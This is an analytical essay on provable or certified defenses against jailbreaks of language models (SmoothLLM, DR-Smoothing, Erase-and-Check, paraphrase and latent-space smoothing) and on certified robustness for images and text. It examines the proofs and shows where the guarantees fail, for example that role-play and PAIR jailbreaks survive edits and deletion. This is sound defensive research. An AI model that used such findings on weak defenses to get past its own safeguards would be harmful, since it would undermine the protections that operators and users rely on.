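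### The theorem for DR-Smoothing

Lin and colleagues take a more general approach and make no assumption about k. Their theorem covers any defense that votes over independent copies, which they say includes both DR-Smoothing and SemanticSmooth. The DSP is at least 1 − ε if

α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε)/(2N)).

In this formula, ε is the permitted probability that the vote lets the attack through, which is not the ε in the case study. For ten copies and a DSP of 95%, the chatbot must refuse each copy with probability at least 0.887.

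The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the share of refusals among N copies is likely to fall below α. If α is far enough above one half, the share will rarely drop below one half. The argument doesn't depend on how the defense makes the copies, so the theorem holds for a paraphrase generator.

The bound gives a condition on α that is sufficient but not necessary, although Lin and colleagues call the bound tight and say that it gives the α the defense requires. The table compares it with the exact requirement from the binomial formula for a DSP of 95%.

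| Copies (N) | α needed in the theorem | α needed exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 1, so impossible | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.887 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.622 | 0.58 |

For two copies, the number Lin and colleagues suggest when speed matters, the exact formula can give a guarantee at this level but the theorem can't.

More importantly, the theorem doesn't provide a value of α for any prompt. It converts a high refusal rate for single copies into an even higher one for the vote. Someone who already has a prompt can estimate its α by sampling. The earlier lower bound of 0.913, from 940 votes out of 1,000, would be enough for a DSP above 95% with ten copies. But an attacker's next prompt has its own α, and the theorem puts no lower limit on it.

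As with SemanticSmooth, adding copies helps only if α is above one half. With 11 copies, the DSP is 0.75 if α is 0.6 and 0.25 if α is 0.4. With 101 copies, the DSP is about 0.98 and 0.02, respectively.

### Whether more editing means more refusals

Lin and colleagues try to link α to the amount of editing. They treat it as a function α(q) of the share q of the text that the defense disrupts, and write

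α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq,

where L is the function's Lipschitz constant. If α(0) is zero, this gives a minimum amount of editing that guarantees the required DSP.

The inequality doesn't follow from Lipschitz continuity. A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change, so it only implies that α(q) lies between α(0) − Lq and α(0) + Lq. The article's step requires a minimum rate at which refusals increase. If an attack still works after every possible edit, α is Lipschitz because it is zero at every q.

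Any assumed minimum rate would have to be high. To reach 0.887 by editing 10% of the text, each additional 1% of editing would have to raise the refusal probability by almost nine percentage points on average. Lin and colleagues don't measure L. In their tests, most PAIR attacks still worked when the defense made character edits to 10% of the text, so the increase for those prompts was probably much smaller.

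They also use L to explain why combining rewriting with random edits works better than random edits alone. They argue that rewriting also changes the prompt, so fewer random edits are needed to reach k changes. This argument assumes that all changes harm the attack equally, but a paraphrase can replace nearly every word of a jailbreak and still keep the scenario that makes it work.

Another of their results fits poorly with the idea that more change means more protection. They plotted how far the defense moved several prompts in a model's internal representation, and the prompts it blocked had moved noticeably less than the ones that got through. The sample was small, and distance in a representation isn't the same as the share of edited text, but the result doesn't support the argument about L.

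### Guarantees that allow for durable attacks

Some jailbreak defenses have guarantees that don't require the attack to be fragile. Erase-and-Check deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a limit d, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

If an attacker adds a suffix of at most d tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. The defense therefore detects such attacks at least as often as the filter detects the same requests without a suffix. This holds for every suffix within the limit, including ones designed to survive edits. Pratap and colleagues cite certified detection rates of 92% and 99% for two filters.

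Erase-and-Check's guarantee restricts where the attacker's text can go. A role-play jailbreak usually mixes the story with the harmful request, so deleting the end doesn't recover a plain request. When Pratap and colleagues tested Erase-and-Check on their fluent jailbreaks, the average attack success rate was 13.2% at all three deletion limits they tried, almost the same as without a defense.

Masking can in principle give a chatbot a guarantee that assumes only a limit on how many tokens the attacker changes. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this by masking the user's part of a prompt and leaving the system's instructions visible. However, its printed condition is too weak. The overlap argument requires p_A − p_B to exceed 2 − 2P, where P is the probability that a copy shows no changed word, but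 the paper uses 1 − 2P. In the earlier example of a 20-word text with two visible words, the paper's condition would certify six changed words with a vote share of only 0.53, although six changes can make even a unanimous vote lose its majority.

### Evidence-based bounds and the word "guaranteed"

Kumarappan and Mehrotra argue that evidence-based bounds are more useful to operators than worst-case assumptions that rarely hold. An organization has to choose how many copies to run and how much text to edit, and it usually accepts some risk. With measured success rates, it can compare settings, see that defending against PAIR requires stronger edits than defending against GCG, and decide whether a few more copies are worth the extra computation. A worst-case certificate for five changed words would be little help in assessing an attack that adds a long suffix or rewrites the whole prompt.

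This is a reasonable case for measuring attack success and using it in a formula, but a weaker one for calling the result a certificate, because readers may assume a certificate covers untested attacks.

In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) raise this concern about certified robustness in general, arguing that words like "guarantee" and "certified" suggest more security than the methods provide. A company that believes its model is certifiably robust may see no need for other protections. They warn that certificates could become security theater, which makes users feel protected but provides little protection.

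A certificate with a valid proof can still protect a wrong label, including when the input is already an attack. For example, a classifier that returns one fixed label with probability 0.75 for every input would get a certificate everywhere and still be useless.

Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that any improvement in robustness helps, even an incomplete one, but they think a false sense of security could draw effort away from other defenses. Another objection is that certificates are currently meant for technical users, who can understand the conditions. Cullen and colleagues answer that people without this background also make decisions about these systems and may overestimate what a certificate means.

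They don't test how users read the word "guaranteed", so the size of the problem is unknown. They call for research on this and point to similar studies of privacy guarantees. The concern seems stronger for the jailbreak results than for the image certificates they mainly discuss, because the Gaussian theorem holds for every classifier and every change within its radius, while a DSP calculated from k holds only if the attack behaves as assumed.

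The title of Lin and colleagues' article describes the defense as "guaranteed", but up to 38% of attacks succeeded against its best version in their main tests. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because those prompts may have had a low α. A reader who saw only the title would probably expect fewer attacks to succeed.

For the case study, an operator could report that about 4% of the tested GCG attacks on Llama-2 still worked after six characters were changed. The operator could add that the defense would refuse a new attack more than 99.99% of the time if at most 5% of that attack's sufficiently altered copies still worked. This keeps the calculation but separates the test result (4%) from the condition on the new attack (5%).

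## Bounding a paraphraser's sensitivity through its token probabilities

A neighborhood guarantee needs a limit on how much a paraphraser's output can change when its input is edited. The guarantees for SmoothLLM and DR-Smoothing don't provide this limit. One way to get it is to restrict the scores from which a language model calculates its token probabilities. No input can then make a token extremely likely or unlikely, so the probability distributions over rewordings of any two texts overlap at least a little.

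### Clipping the scores

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The probability of token v is

p(v) = exp(u_v/T) / Σ exp(u_w/T),

where u_v is the logit of v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random as it rises. Clipping raises every logit below a limit b₁ to b₁ and lowers every logit above b₂ to b₂.

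*Locally Differentially Private Document Generation Using Zero Shot Prompting* (Utpala, Hooker and Chen, 2023) applies this to DP-Prompt, which has a language model paraphrase a document to hide who wrote it. The guarantee is local differential privacy, which holds with parameter ε if, for any two inputs, no output is more than e^ε times as likely from one as from the other. When ε is small, someone who sees the output learns little about the input.

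The proof takes two texts, x and x′, and compares the probability of the same next token after the same partial paraphrase. The numerators of the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most exp((b₂ − b₁)/T), and so do the denominators. One probability is therefore at most exp(2(b₂ − b₁)/T) times the other. Multiplying over n tokens gives

ε = 2n(b₂ − b₁)/T.

The paper's appendix restates the theorem without the 2, but the proof there keeps it.

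Mattern, Weggenmann and Kerschbaum (2022), in *The Limits of Word Level Differential Privacy*, had already noticed that sampling tokens at temperature T is a case of the exponential mechanism, a standard tool of differential privacy. In their analysis, each token adds 2Δ/T to ε, where Δ is the most that any logit can change between two inputs.

Utpala and colleagues point out that the bound requires sampling from the whole vocabulary. If a cutoff excludes a token for x′ but not for x, the token's probability is zero given x′ and positive given x, so no finite ε can bound the ratio between them. SemanticSmooth uses a cutoff, so the bound does not hold for it.

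The limits b₁ and b₂ must also be known. ChatGPT's logits aren't accessible, so Utpala and colleagues ran it without clipping and argued that the guarantee still holds because logits are always finite in practice. That may be true, but a certificate requires a numerical value for ε, which can't be calculated without the limits. Utpala and colleagues also assumed that the model never saw the private documents in training. A certificate doesn't require this assumption, because the calculation uses only the limits on the logits.

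### From privacy to a certificate

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) connected this kind of bound to robustness in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*. They treated an image as a database and its pixels as the records. If changing a few records can only slightly change the distribution of a program's output, then changing a few pixels can only slightly change a classifier's average scores. Any calculation that uses only the private output has the same guarantee, so the argument works for any classifier applied after the noise is added.

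Their condition for the winning label to stay the same is p_A > e^(2ε) · p_B. A more general version allows a small exception probability, which is zero for DP-Prompt. With two labels and a winning vote share of 0.91, the condition holds for ε up to about 1.16.

A less demanding condition follows from half of their argument when there are only two labels. Label B has a share of 1 − p_A at x, so its share at x′ is at most e^ε(1 − p_A). Label A wins at x′ if this is below one half, which means

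ε < ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))).

For a vote share of 0.91, the limit is 1.71. A share of 0.999 would raise it only to 6.2.

The ε in this condition, like p_A, applies to a single rewording, however many the defense votes over. A privacy calculation has to cover all the rewordings, because an observer may see them all. *DP-GTR* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) generates a group of private paraphrases of one prompt, and the total ε grows in proportion to the size of the group.

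### The cost of thirty tokens

Suppose a paraphraser writes 30 tokens at temperature 1, with logits clipped to a range of 10. The formula gives ε = 2 × 30 × 10 = 600, but the certificate allows at most 1.71. Under this bound, a rewording could be 10²⁶⁰ times as likely from one text as from another. More sampling couldn't compensate, because establishing a high enough vote share at 99.9% confidence would take more than 10²⁶¹ unanimous votes.

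Raising the temperature to 350 would bring ε down to 1.71. The table shows how this affects the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000. It assumes the case that most favors a clear choice, in which one token has the highest allowed logit and all the others have the lowest.

| Temperature | ε for 30 tokens | Probability of the best token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,200 | above 99.9% |
| 1 | 600 | 31% |
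| 2 | 300 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 60 | 0.005% |
| 350 | 1.71 | 0.002% |

At temperature 350, the best token is only 3% more likely than any other, so the paraphrase is 30 tokens picked almost uniformly at random. Even at ε = 600, a model that gives the correct next token the highest allowed logit and every other token the lowest would produce the correct one less than a third of the time. Narrowing the clipping range has the same effect as raising the temperature, because only their ratio matters. Shortening the paraphrase doesn't solve the problem, because a single token at temperature 1 already has an ε of 20.

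ε has to be so large because the vocabulary is large. For one token to have a 50% chance of being chosen over 49,999 others, its logit divided by the temperature must exceed theirs by about 10.8, which gives an ε of almost 22 per token under the formula. *ER-AE* (2019), which describes another private text generator, also notes that the exponential mechanism needs a large ε to produce meaningful results from a whole vocabulary.

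In experiments with DP-Prompt, the text degrades badly while ε is still far above 1.71. In *Thinking Outside of the Differential Privacy Box*, Meisenbacher and Matthes (2024) used DP-Prompt to rewrite blog posts with Flan-T5-base, a small Google model whose logits they clipped to a range of 26.71. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text less predictable. The original posts had a perplexity of 41, and the rewritten ones had 905 at an ε of 250 per token, 1,234 at 50, and 8,770 at 25.

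One post described getting paid to repair a computer and having a good night out. At ε = 100 per token, the output copied much of the post almost word for word. At ε = 50, it was "the food started okay, was slow so I renovated a locker monday", and at ε = 25, it was a string of unrelated words and fragments in several languages.

Paraphrases in these tests had at most 64 tokens, and at that length 25 per token adds up to 1,600. A certificate at a vote share of 0.91 would need a temperature of about 2,000, compared with the 2.1 that produced the string of fragments. The formal guarantee didn't hold even in these tests, because they limited sampling to the 50 most likely tokens. Sampling from the whole vocabulary would probably have made the text worse.

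Mattern and colleagues report much better text at what looks like a tiny ε. At temperature 20, their paraphrases of film reviews had a perplexity of 37, lower than the original reviews' 44.5. This is hard to reconcile with their requirement that all logits lie between 0 and 1. The most likely token would then be at most about 5% more likely than the least likely one at that temperature, which would produce nonsense. They probably didn't fully enforce this requirement in their experiments.

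### One vote for every text

If a paraphraser did have an ε of 1.7, and label A got 0.91 of the vote on one text, A would win the vote on every possible text, because local differential privacy covers every pair of inputs. A sentiment classifier that certified one glowing review as positive would have to label every complaint as positive too. A chatbot that certified its refusal of one harmful prompt would also have to refuse every harmless one.

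So if g labels any two texts differently, no text can meet the condition for this certificate. This is an inference from the definition of local differential privacy, not a published result about paraphrase defenses. Mattern and colleagues make a similar point about privacy: a small ε forces every submitted record to look like every other, which makes the collected data "essentially useless".

The formula may overstate a real paraphraser's privacy loss. Li, Grivet Sébert and colleagues (*Beyond Theoretical Bounds*, 2026) argue that the actual loss can be far below the stated ε, and that methods with the same ε can differ widely. They test this by giving an attacker a rewritten text and several possible originals, and measuring how often the attacker picks the right one. Such a test can show that a method leaks information, but a certificate needs proof that no other pair of texts is easier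 to tell apart than the ones tested.

Computing ε more precisely wouldn't yield a certificate. Suppose f labels 91% of the rewordings of a favorable review as positive, but only 9% of the rewordings of a complaint. The paraphraser's true ε is then at least ln(0.91/0.09), or about 2.31, which is above the limit of 1.71. Any paraphraser that preserves enough meaning for f to separate the two reviews this well has too large an ε for the certificate.

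Lecuyer and colleagues avoid the problem because their guarantee covers only images within a chosen distance of each other, so a photograph of a panda and one of a bus can still get different labels. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes WordDP, a similar certificate for text that treats a sentence as a database and its words as records. The certificate covers a limited number of word substitutions.

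### Bounds that grow with distance

Metric differential privacy replaces the fixed ε with ε·d(x, x′), where d is a distance between texts. Similar texts must then have similar output distributions, but very different texts can have very different ones. With two labels, the calculation used above gives a certificate for every x′ for which

d(x, x′) < ln(1/(2(1 − p_A)))/ε.

At a vote share of 0.91, this distance is 1.71/ε. A smaller ε covers more distant texts but requires more noise, much like a larger σ for images.

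The usual method for text works one word at a time. It represents each word by a vector, called an embedding, adds random noise to the vector, and writes the word whose embedding is closest to the result. *Disentangling the Linguistic Competence of Privacy-Preserving BERT* (2023) gives the guarantee for one word. If two words can produce the same output, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities of doing so is at most ε times the distance between their embeddings. For a sentence, the bound is ε times the sum of the distances at each position.

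Mattern and colleagues tested a method of this kind on film reviews, using 50-dimensional embeddings. The table lists their perplexity scores alongside two quantities calculated from ε: the total distance a certificate would cover at a vote share of 0.91, and the average length of the noise added to each word, which is 50/ε for this type of noise.

| ε | Total distance covered | Average noise per word | Perplexity (originals: 44.5) |
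|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.29 | 8.3 | 5,003 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 6.3 | 3,544 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 5.0 | 1,414 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 4.2 | 512 |

At every setting, the noise on each word is about 29 times as large as the total change the certificate covers. Even close synonyms usually lie more than 0.3 apart in embeddings like these, so none of the four certificates would probably cover even one synonym swap. Covering one would require a smaller ε, which would make the text even less readable. At ε = 8, 17.3% of the words Mattern and colleagues tested already changed part of speech, such as from noun to adjective, which usually makes a sentence ungrammatical.

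*DP-GTR* also says that noise on embeddings can make a text less coherent, and *Differentially-Private Text Rewriting reshapes Linguistic Style* (2026) says that changing words in isolation tends to produce disjointed sentences. According to the 2026 paper, rewriting the whole text preserves grammar better but often makes personal or persuasive writing read more like an impersonal report. This could affect a classifier that relies on tone.

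The distance is a poor measure of meaning. Mattern and colleagues compare "Today I feel great" with "I feel great today", which mean the same but have different words in every position, so the distance between them is well above zero. The guarantee also applies only to texts of the same length, so one extra word puts a text outside the certificate, as it does with masking.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mask-Free Privacy Extraction and Rewriting*, instead limit the damage by finding the sensitive phrases in a text, using clipped logits to rewrite only those phrases, and copying everything else. They say that word-by-word replacement often destroys sentence structure because it adds noise to every word, sensitive or not. Their guarantee covers texts that differ only inside the detected phrases, so two texts that differ elsewhere can still get different votes.

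This would still fail as a robustness certificate because ε is too large. If the system rewrites only five tokens, with a logit range of 10 at temperature 1, ε is 100. If ε did fall to 1.71, the vote would have to stay the same whatever the detected phrases were, even if they contained the whole harmful request. The guarantee also takes the detected phrases as given, but an attacker's edit could change which phrases the system detects.

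A better paraphraser could write more natural sentences, but it would still have to hide the words that an attacker may change. Suppose the attacker replaces "sofa" with "chair", and the paraphraser mentions a sofa in 90% of its rewordings of the first text and 10% of its rewordings of the second. The total variation distance between the two distributions of rewordings is then at least 0.8, so even a unanimous vote on the first text would not guarantee the same majority on the second. With a vote share of 0.91, that guarantee would require the two percentages to be less than 41 points apart. The paraphraser would therefore have to name the wrong piece of furniture in a large share of its rewordings.

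## Certificates stated in a generator's latent space

Many image generators turn a latent code, a vector of numbers, into an image. Adding Gaussian noise to the code gives varied but realistic images. We have no formula for the distribution of these images, but we know the distribution of the codes exactly, so Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to the codes.

The theorem holds for any classifier, including one that first turns a code into an image and then labels the image with f. If label A has a vote share of p_A around one code, it also wins the vote around every code within distance

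R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

This is the Gaussian formula with p_B set to 1 − p_A, its highest possible value. With σ = 1 and a vote share of 0.95, R is 1.64. But an attacker changes the image or text that the system receives, not the latent code. A latent certificate therefore protects the system only if we know how a change to the input affects the code and everything else that the generator uses.

### A perturbation set learned from examples

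No formula covers all the ways fog can change a photograph, but people can collect pairs of photographs with and without fog. Wong and Kolter train a generator on such pairs. They call it g, but G is used here because g already stands for the smoothed classifier. G takes an image x and a code z and returns an altered version of x. The learned perturbation set is

S(x) = {G(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε},

which contains every image that G can make from x with a code of length ε or less. One code might add fog to x and another might blur it.

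The generator is part of a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of three networks. During training, the encoder takes x and its altered version x̃ and outputs a distribution of codes for the difference between them. The decoder, G, takes x and a code drawn from this distribution and is trained to reproduce x̃. The prior network takes only x and outputs a distribution of codes for its altered versions. Training penalizes both errors in the reproduction and differences between the encoder's distribution and the prior network's. After training, G can generate new altered versions of x without the encoder, using codes drawn from the prior network's distribution.

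Wong and Kolter measure latent distance in standard deviations from the mean of that distribution. They set ε to the largest distance the encoder gave any altered image in a validation set, which was 28 for corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. They deliberately chose the maximum because, for testing attacks, they consider a set that is too large better than one that leaves out real changes.

### How closely the learned set matches real changes

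Wong and Kolter propose two criteria for a good perturbation set. The necessary-subset criterion requires S(x) to contain an image close to the real altered image x̃. The sufficient-likelihood criterion requires random codes to give x̃ a high enough average probability, so that sampling often produces changes like the real ones. A worst-case test requires the first criterion to hold, and meeting the second makes the generator useful for producing extra training images.

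Wong and Kolter prove that a conditional variational autoencoder satisfies both criteria if its training goes well enough. The guarantees tighten as the autoencoder reproduces x̃ more accurately and as the encoder's distribution gets closer to the prior network's. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the result as holding "under favorable optimization conditions". Wong and Kolter's theorems apply these conditions to each pair of images separately, so good results on the training pairs don't guarantee anything about a new alteration.

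An image can also be close to S(x) without belonging to it. On CIFAR-10, the nearest generated image that Wong and Kolter found had an average squared error of 0.005 per pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is a Euclidean distance of about 3.9 over the whole image, while the Gaussian example with σ = 0.5 and a vote share of 0.95 had a certified radius of only 0.82. A classifier could therefore label the generated image correctly and the real one wrongly.

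S(x) can also contain images that should have a different label or no clear label. Neither criterion limits how bad the worst image in the set can be. Wong and Kolter give an example of a function whose average error approaches zero while its maximum error grows without limit. In their lighting experiments, attacks at the full radius began to cast dark shadows over objects, so a certificate that covers such an image may require the classifier to recognize an object that is no longer visible.

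### Certified results for corruptions and lighting

The CIFAR-10 experiment used 12 kinds of corruption at their highest severity, including fog, snow, blur and JPEG compression. Wong and Kolter certified each image with 10,000 noisy codes at 99.9% confidence. They reported results at latent radii of 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2, which contain 25%, 50% and 75% of the corruptions. They chose three noise levels, each just high enough for a unanimous vote to certify one of these radii.

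| Noise (σ) | Accuracy on original images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The 86.7% at radius 2.7 looks suspicious because it equals the accuracy on original images. At σ = 3.19, a radius of 2.7 requires a vote share of about 0.80, and a radius of 3.9 requires about 0.89. If the 86.7% is right, every correctly labeled image had a share of at least 0.80, yet more than half fell short of 0.89. This is possible but unlikely, so the 39.4% at radius 3.9 is safer to rely on.

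No image got a certificate at 10.2. Wong and Kolter suggest that the noise takes codes too close to the edge of the learned set, and give a typical length of 23 for the noisy codes. That length fits σ = 1, but noise at σ = 3.19 would be much longer. Their description of the network implies roughly 500 latent dimensions, which would give a typical noise length of about 71, far beyond the set's radius of 28. Most of the votes would come from images unlike any the generator learned to make. The theorem still holds for such images, but a unanimous vote becomes much less likely.

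The radii have some practical meaning here because different corruptions lie at different distances. A radius of 5 contains all the motion blur, defocus blur and JPEG compression in the data, but leaves out frost, fog, snow and two other kinds of corruption. Wong and Kolter found this by looking at where the encoder had placed known corruptions, and the training does not guarantee such an order.

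The lighting experiment used about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The classifier had to label every pixel with a material, such as fabric or plastic. Under changed lighting, it labeled 30.7% of pixels correctly, and 12.4% were both correct and certified at radius 7.35, which contains half of the lighting changes. These figures are low, but the task was hard even without a certificate, since a model trained directly on the varied lighting labeled 45.2% of pixels correctly.

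### Which image the generator receives

To calculate a certificate, Wong and Kolter keep x fixed and add noise η to the code. The certificate guarantees that, for every shift δ of length less than R, label A wins the vote over

G(δ + η, x).

A certificate stated in a generator's latent space covers the votes centered on the images that the generator makes from x with latent codes inside the certified radius. It doesn't guarantee that the classifier f labels each of those images A, because f only has to return A for most of the noisy codes in each vote.

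Now suppose the system is in use and an attacker submits x̃ = G(δ, x), an image that belongs to the learned set exactly. The prediction procedure in Wong and Kolter's pseudocode draws random codes, gives each one to the generator together with the image it has received, and counts the labels. The system has received x̃, so it votes over

G(η, x̃).

The certificate covers this vote only if adding the change η to x̃ has the same effect as adding δ + η to x. The autoencoder's training does not ensure this. If x is a clear photograph and x̃ is a foggy one, the certificate concerns corruptions of the clear photograph, but the system votes over corruptions of the foggy one. The prior network also takes x̃ as input, so it may give the codes a different center and scale than it would for x.

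Passing the original x to the generator would fix the mismatch, but the attacker doesn't supply x, and a system that had x could classify it directly. Wong and Kolter recommend training the generator on unaltered images when available, because this produces a better perturbation set. As a result, the generator in the CIFAR-10 experiment never learned to start from a foggy image. The lighting generator learned from random pairs of lighting conditions, but that doesn't guarantee that changing the lighting twice gives the same result as changing it once.

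So the certificates in the table are not neighborhood guarantees for a deployed system. This is an inference from the published procedure, and Wong and Kolter don't discuss the issue. The measured accuracy of 92.5% on corrupted images suggests that the vote works well on ordinary corruptions, but that rate is not certified.

A latent certificate can still be useful for comparing classifiers on images from a generator. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) uses one to compare a standard bird classifier with a version that first identifies human-readable concepts. The standard classifier generally had larger certified radii, but the paper limits its conclusion to images that the generator produces.

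### Changes that combine

For some simple changes, the certificate does carry over to the image that the system receives. If an attacker shifts a photograph 5 pixels to the right and the defense shifts it another 3, the result is a single shift of 8. *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) uses the established term "resolvable" for a family of changes in which any two successive changes amount to one change from the same family. When the amounts add, as they do for shifts, the Gaussian theorem gives the radius directly. On ImageNet, Korzh and colleagues certified 49% of images against shifts of up to 56 pixels in each direction.

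Even simple brightness changes can fail to combine in this way. Suppose a pixel has brightness 200. The attacker adds 80, but the image format caps the result at 255, so when the defense subtracts 80, the pixel ends at 175. If the two changes had been combined before the cap, it would have stayed at 200. Zoom blur and pixelation also lose information that a later change can't restore.

Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, certify such changes by training a surrogate, a neural network that imitates the change. The surrogate has the form

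τ(θ, x) = H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)),

where θ is the severity of the change, such as the amount of blur. F₂ turns the image into an internal representation, F₁ turns the severity into numbers to add to it, and H turns the sum back into an image. The defense adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the severity. It also adds noise with standard deviation σ₂ to the internal representation, which has as many dimensions as the image.

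The additional noise is there because the changes don't combine perfectly. Let D be the largest mismatch between the way the internal representation of an already altered image responds to a little more severity and the fixed response that F₁ provides. The certified radius, measured in severity, is

R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))/(2M), with M² = 1/σ₁² + D²/σ₂².

If D is zero, this is the ordinary Gaussian radius, which is again 0.82 for σ₁ = 0.5 and vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05. If D is 0.2 and σ₂ is 0.1, the radius falls to 0.58. More internal noise would reduce the effect of the mismatch but also make the images harder to classify.

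Unlike Wong and Kolter's certificate, this one covers the vote that the system takes when it receives an altered image. But it covers alterations made by the surrogate, and a real camera may blur an image slightly differently. Hao and colleagues therefore prove that the radius for the real change is greater than

R(1 − Aε),

where ε is an upper limit on the difference between the surrogate's image and the real one, and A depends on how sensitive the surrogate's layers are. If A is 2 and ε is 0.05, a radius of 0.58 shrinks to 0.52. If Aε reaches 1, no certificate remains.

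Hao and colleagues say that the approximation error is negligible in practice and that their results include the correction, but they report no values for A or ε. This matters because ε has to limit the error for every image and severity that the certificate covers, so a low average error on test images wouldn't be enough. They also find D by numerical search, and if the search misses the largest mismatch, the radius will be too large. They consider this search manageable for changes with few parameters but difficult for changes with many.

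The method gave the first nonzero certified accuracies in the paper's comparison for several complicated changes. On CIFAR-10, these were 44.6% for zoom blur, 45.3% for pixelation and 25.0% for defocus blur. Accuracy under adaptive attacks was always slightly higher than certified accuracy, for instance 49.2% for pixelation. This is consistent with the certificates being valid, although failed attacks can't prove that they are.

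### Gaussian noise on an encoding of text

*Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) applies latent noise to text. Its method, CISS, encodes a text x as a vector s(x), adds Gaussian noise, and has a classifier label the text from the noisy vector alone. Given an altered text x̂, CISS encodes it the same way, so its vote is centered on s(x̂).

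The vote on x̂ is therefore certain to match the vote on x if s(x̂) lies within the Gaussian radius R of s(x). Zhao and colleagues calculate an upper bound R̂ on the distance between s(x) and s(x̂) for every allowed x̂. If R̂ is at most R, the certificate covers them all.

The allowed texts are those that an attacker can make by replacing words with synonyms from a fixed table, with no limit on the number of replacements. To find R̂, CISS uses interval bound propagation:

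1. For each word, it finds the lowest and highest value that any allowed synonym gives to each number in the word's vector.
2. It passes these ranges through the encoder layer by layer, and calculates a range for every number in the final encoding.
3. It takes the greatest possible change in each number and combines these changes into one distance with Pythagoras' theorem.

Suppose an encoding has just two numbers, 1.0 and 2.0, and synonyms can move the first anywhere from 0.7 to 1.2 and the second anywhere from 1.6 to 2.3. The greatest changes are 0.3 and 0.4, so R̂ is 0.5. With σ = 1, a vote share of at least 0.69 certifies every combination of synonyms. Zhao and colleagues used σ = 1 and 30,000 noisy copies at 99.9% confidence, so even a unanimous vote could certify a distance of only about 3.5.

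The ranges in step 2 get wider with every layer, because the calculation allows all the numbers to take their worst values at once, even when no text produces that combination. In a deep network such as BERT, they become too wide to be useful. CISS therefore uses a shallow encoder and puts BERT after the noise, so the interval calculation only has to cover the encoder and the Gaussian theorem covers everything after it.

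Training penalizes texts for which R̂ is not well below R, so the encoder learns to place synonyms close together. Zhao and colleagues interpret the noise as a causal intervention that removes the influence of writing style, but the proof doesn't depend on this interpretation.

The table shows the percentage of reviews that each method classified correctly and certified against every allowed combination of synonyms. All three methods used the same synonym table. The first method is interval bound propagation through an entire shallow classifier.

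| Method | YELP reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds alone | 83.81% | 68.60% |
| SAFER | 80.63% | 69.20% |
| CISS | 90.58% | 76.45% |

In its own experiments, SAFER reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB, but with a different synonym table, which Zhao and colleagues describe as simpler. Certified accuracies are comparable only when the perturbation sets are the same.

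Zhao and colleagues also tested an attack that paraphrases a review by changing its sentence structure, adds irrelevant sentences and replaces words. CISS scored 80.7% on YELP and 74.4% on IMDB, about seven points above the next best method on each. They call these figures certified accuracies in the caption of their results table but empirical in the text. Any certificate here would cover only the word replacements, because R̂ doesn't account for the new sentence structure.

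### What a paraphraser would need

A paraphraser could follow the design of CISS by encoding a prompt, adding Gaussian noise to the encoding, and decoding the result into a new text. The decoder and f together form a classifier of noisy vectors, so the Gaussian theorem applies even though words are discrete. If the encodings of two prompts are 0.5 apart and σ is 1, the total variation distance between the distributions of their rewordings is at most 0.20.

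The model that writes the paraphrase must receive only the noisy encoding. An ordinary language model reads the whole prompt as it writes, so adding a random code to its input would recreate the problem with Wong and Kolter's generator. The codes would have the same distribution for "buy a sofa" and "purchase a sofa", but the same code could produce different paraphrases from the two prompts.

The design would also need a limit on how far any prompt in the perturbation set can move the encoding. CISS gets this limit from a list of synonyms at each position. No such list exists for all the ways of expressing a request, which may differ in length, word order and number of sentences. Checking a random sample of paraphrases wouldn't provide a limit, because an attacker could search for a paraphrase whose encoding lies outside the radius.

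Saying that a prompt is safe within a latent radius of 1.64 doesn't tell users which changes to the text are covered. If we double every number in the encoding and the decoder halves them again, the system without noise behaves exactly as before, but every latent distance doubles. The scale also meant little in CISS, where changing σ from 0.5 to 4 left certified accuracy on YELP between 90.1% and 90.5% because the encoder adapted to the noise during training. The synonym table connects the certificate to changes in the text.

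This approach avoids the main problem with clipping a language model's scores, because a stable vote on one prompt doesn't force the same label on every other prompt. With σ = 1 and vote shares of 0.95, a request the chatbot answers and one it refuses can both have certificates if their encodings are at least 3.3 apart. The encoder would have to keep such requests apart while placing all allowed rewordings of each one close together.

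*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies models that accept both images and text, but leaves text-based generative models for future work. It describes choosing a distribution for "noisy prompts" as an open problem, because text has no direct counterpart to Gaussian noise. *CluCERT* (2025) randomizes the words themselves instead of a latent code.

*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the token vectors of a user's prompt. It presents this defense, RESTA, as analogous to randomized smoothing. With ordinary Gaussian noise and a vote on a final label, the theorem could certify a limited number of token replacements. If each replacement moved a token's vector by a distance σ, one replacement would require a vote share above 0.84, four would require 0.977 and nine would require 0.9987. This calculation wouldn't cover inserting a token,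 because that would shift all later tokens.

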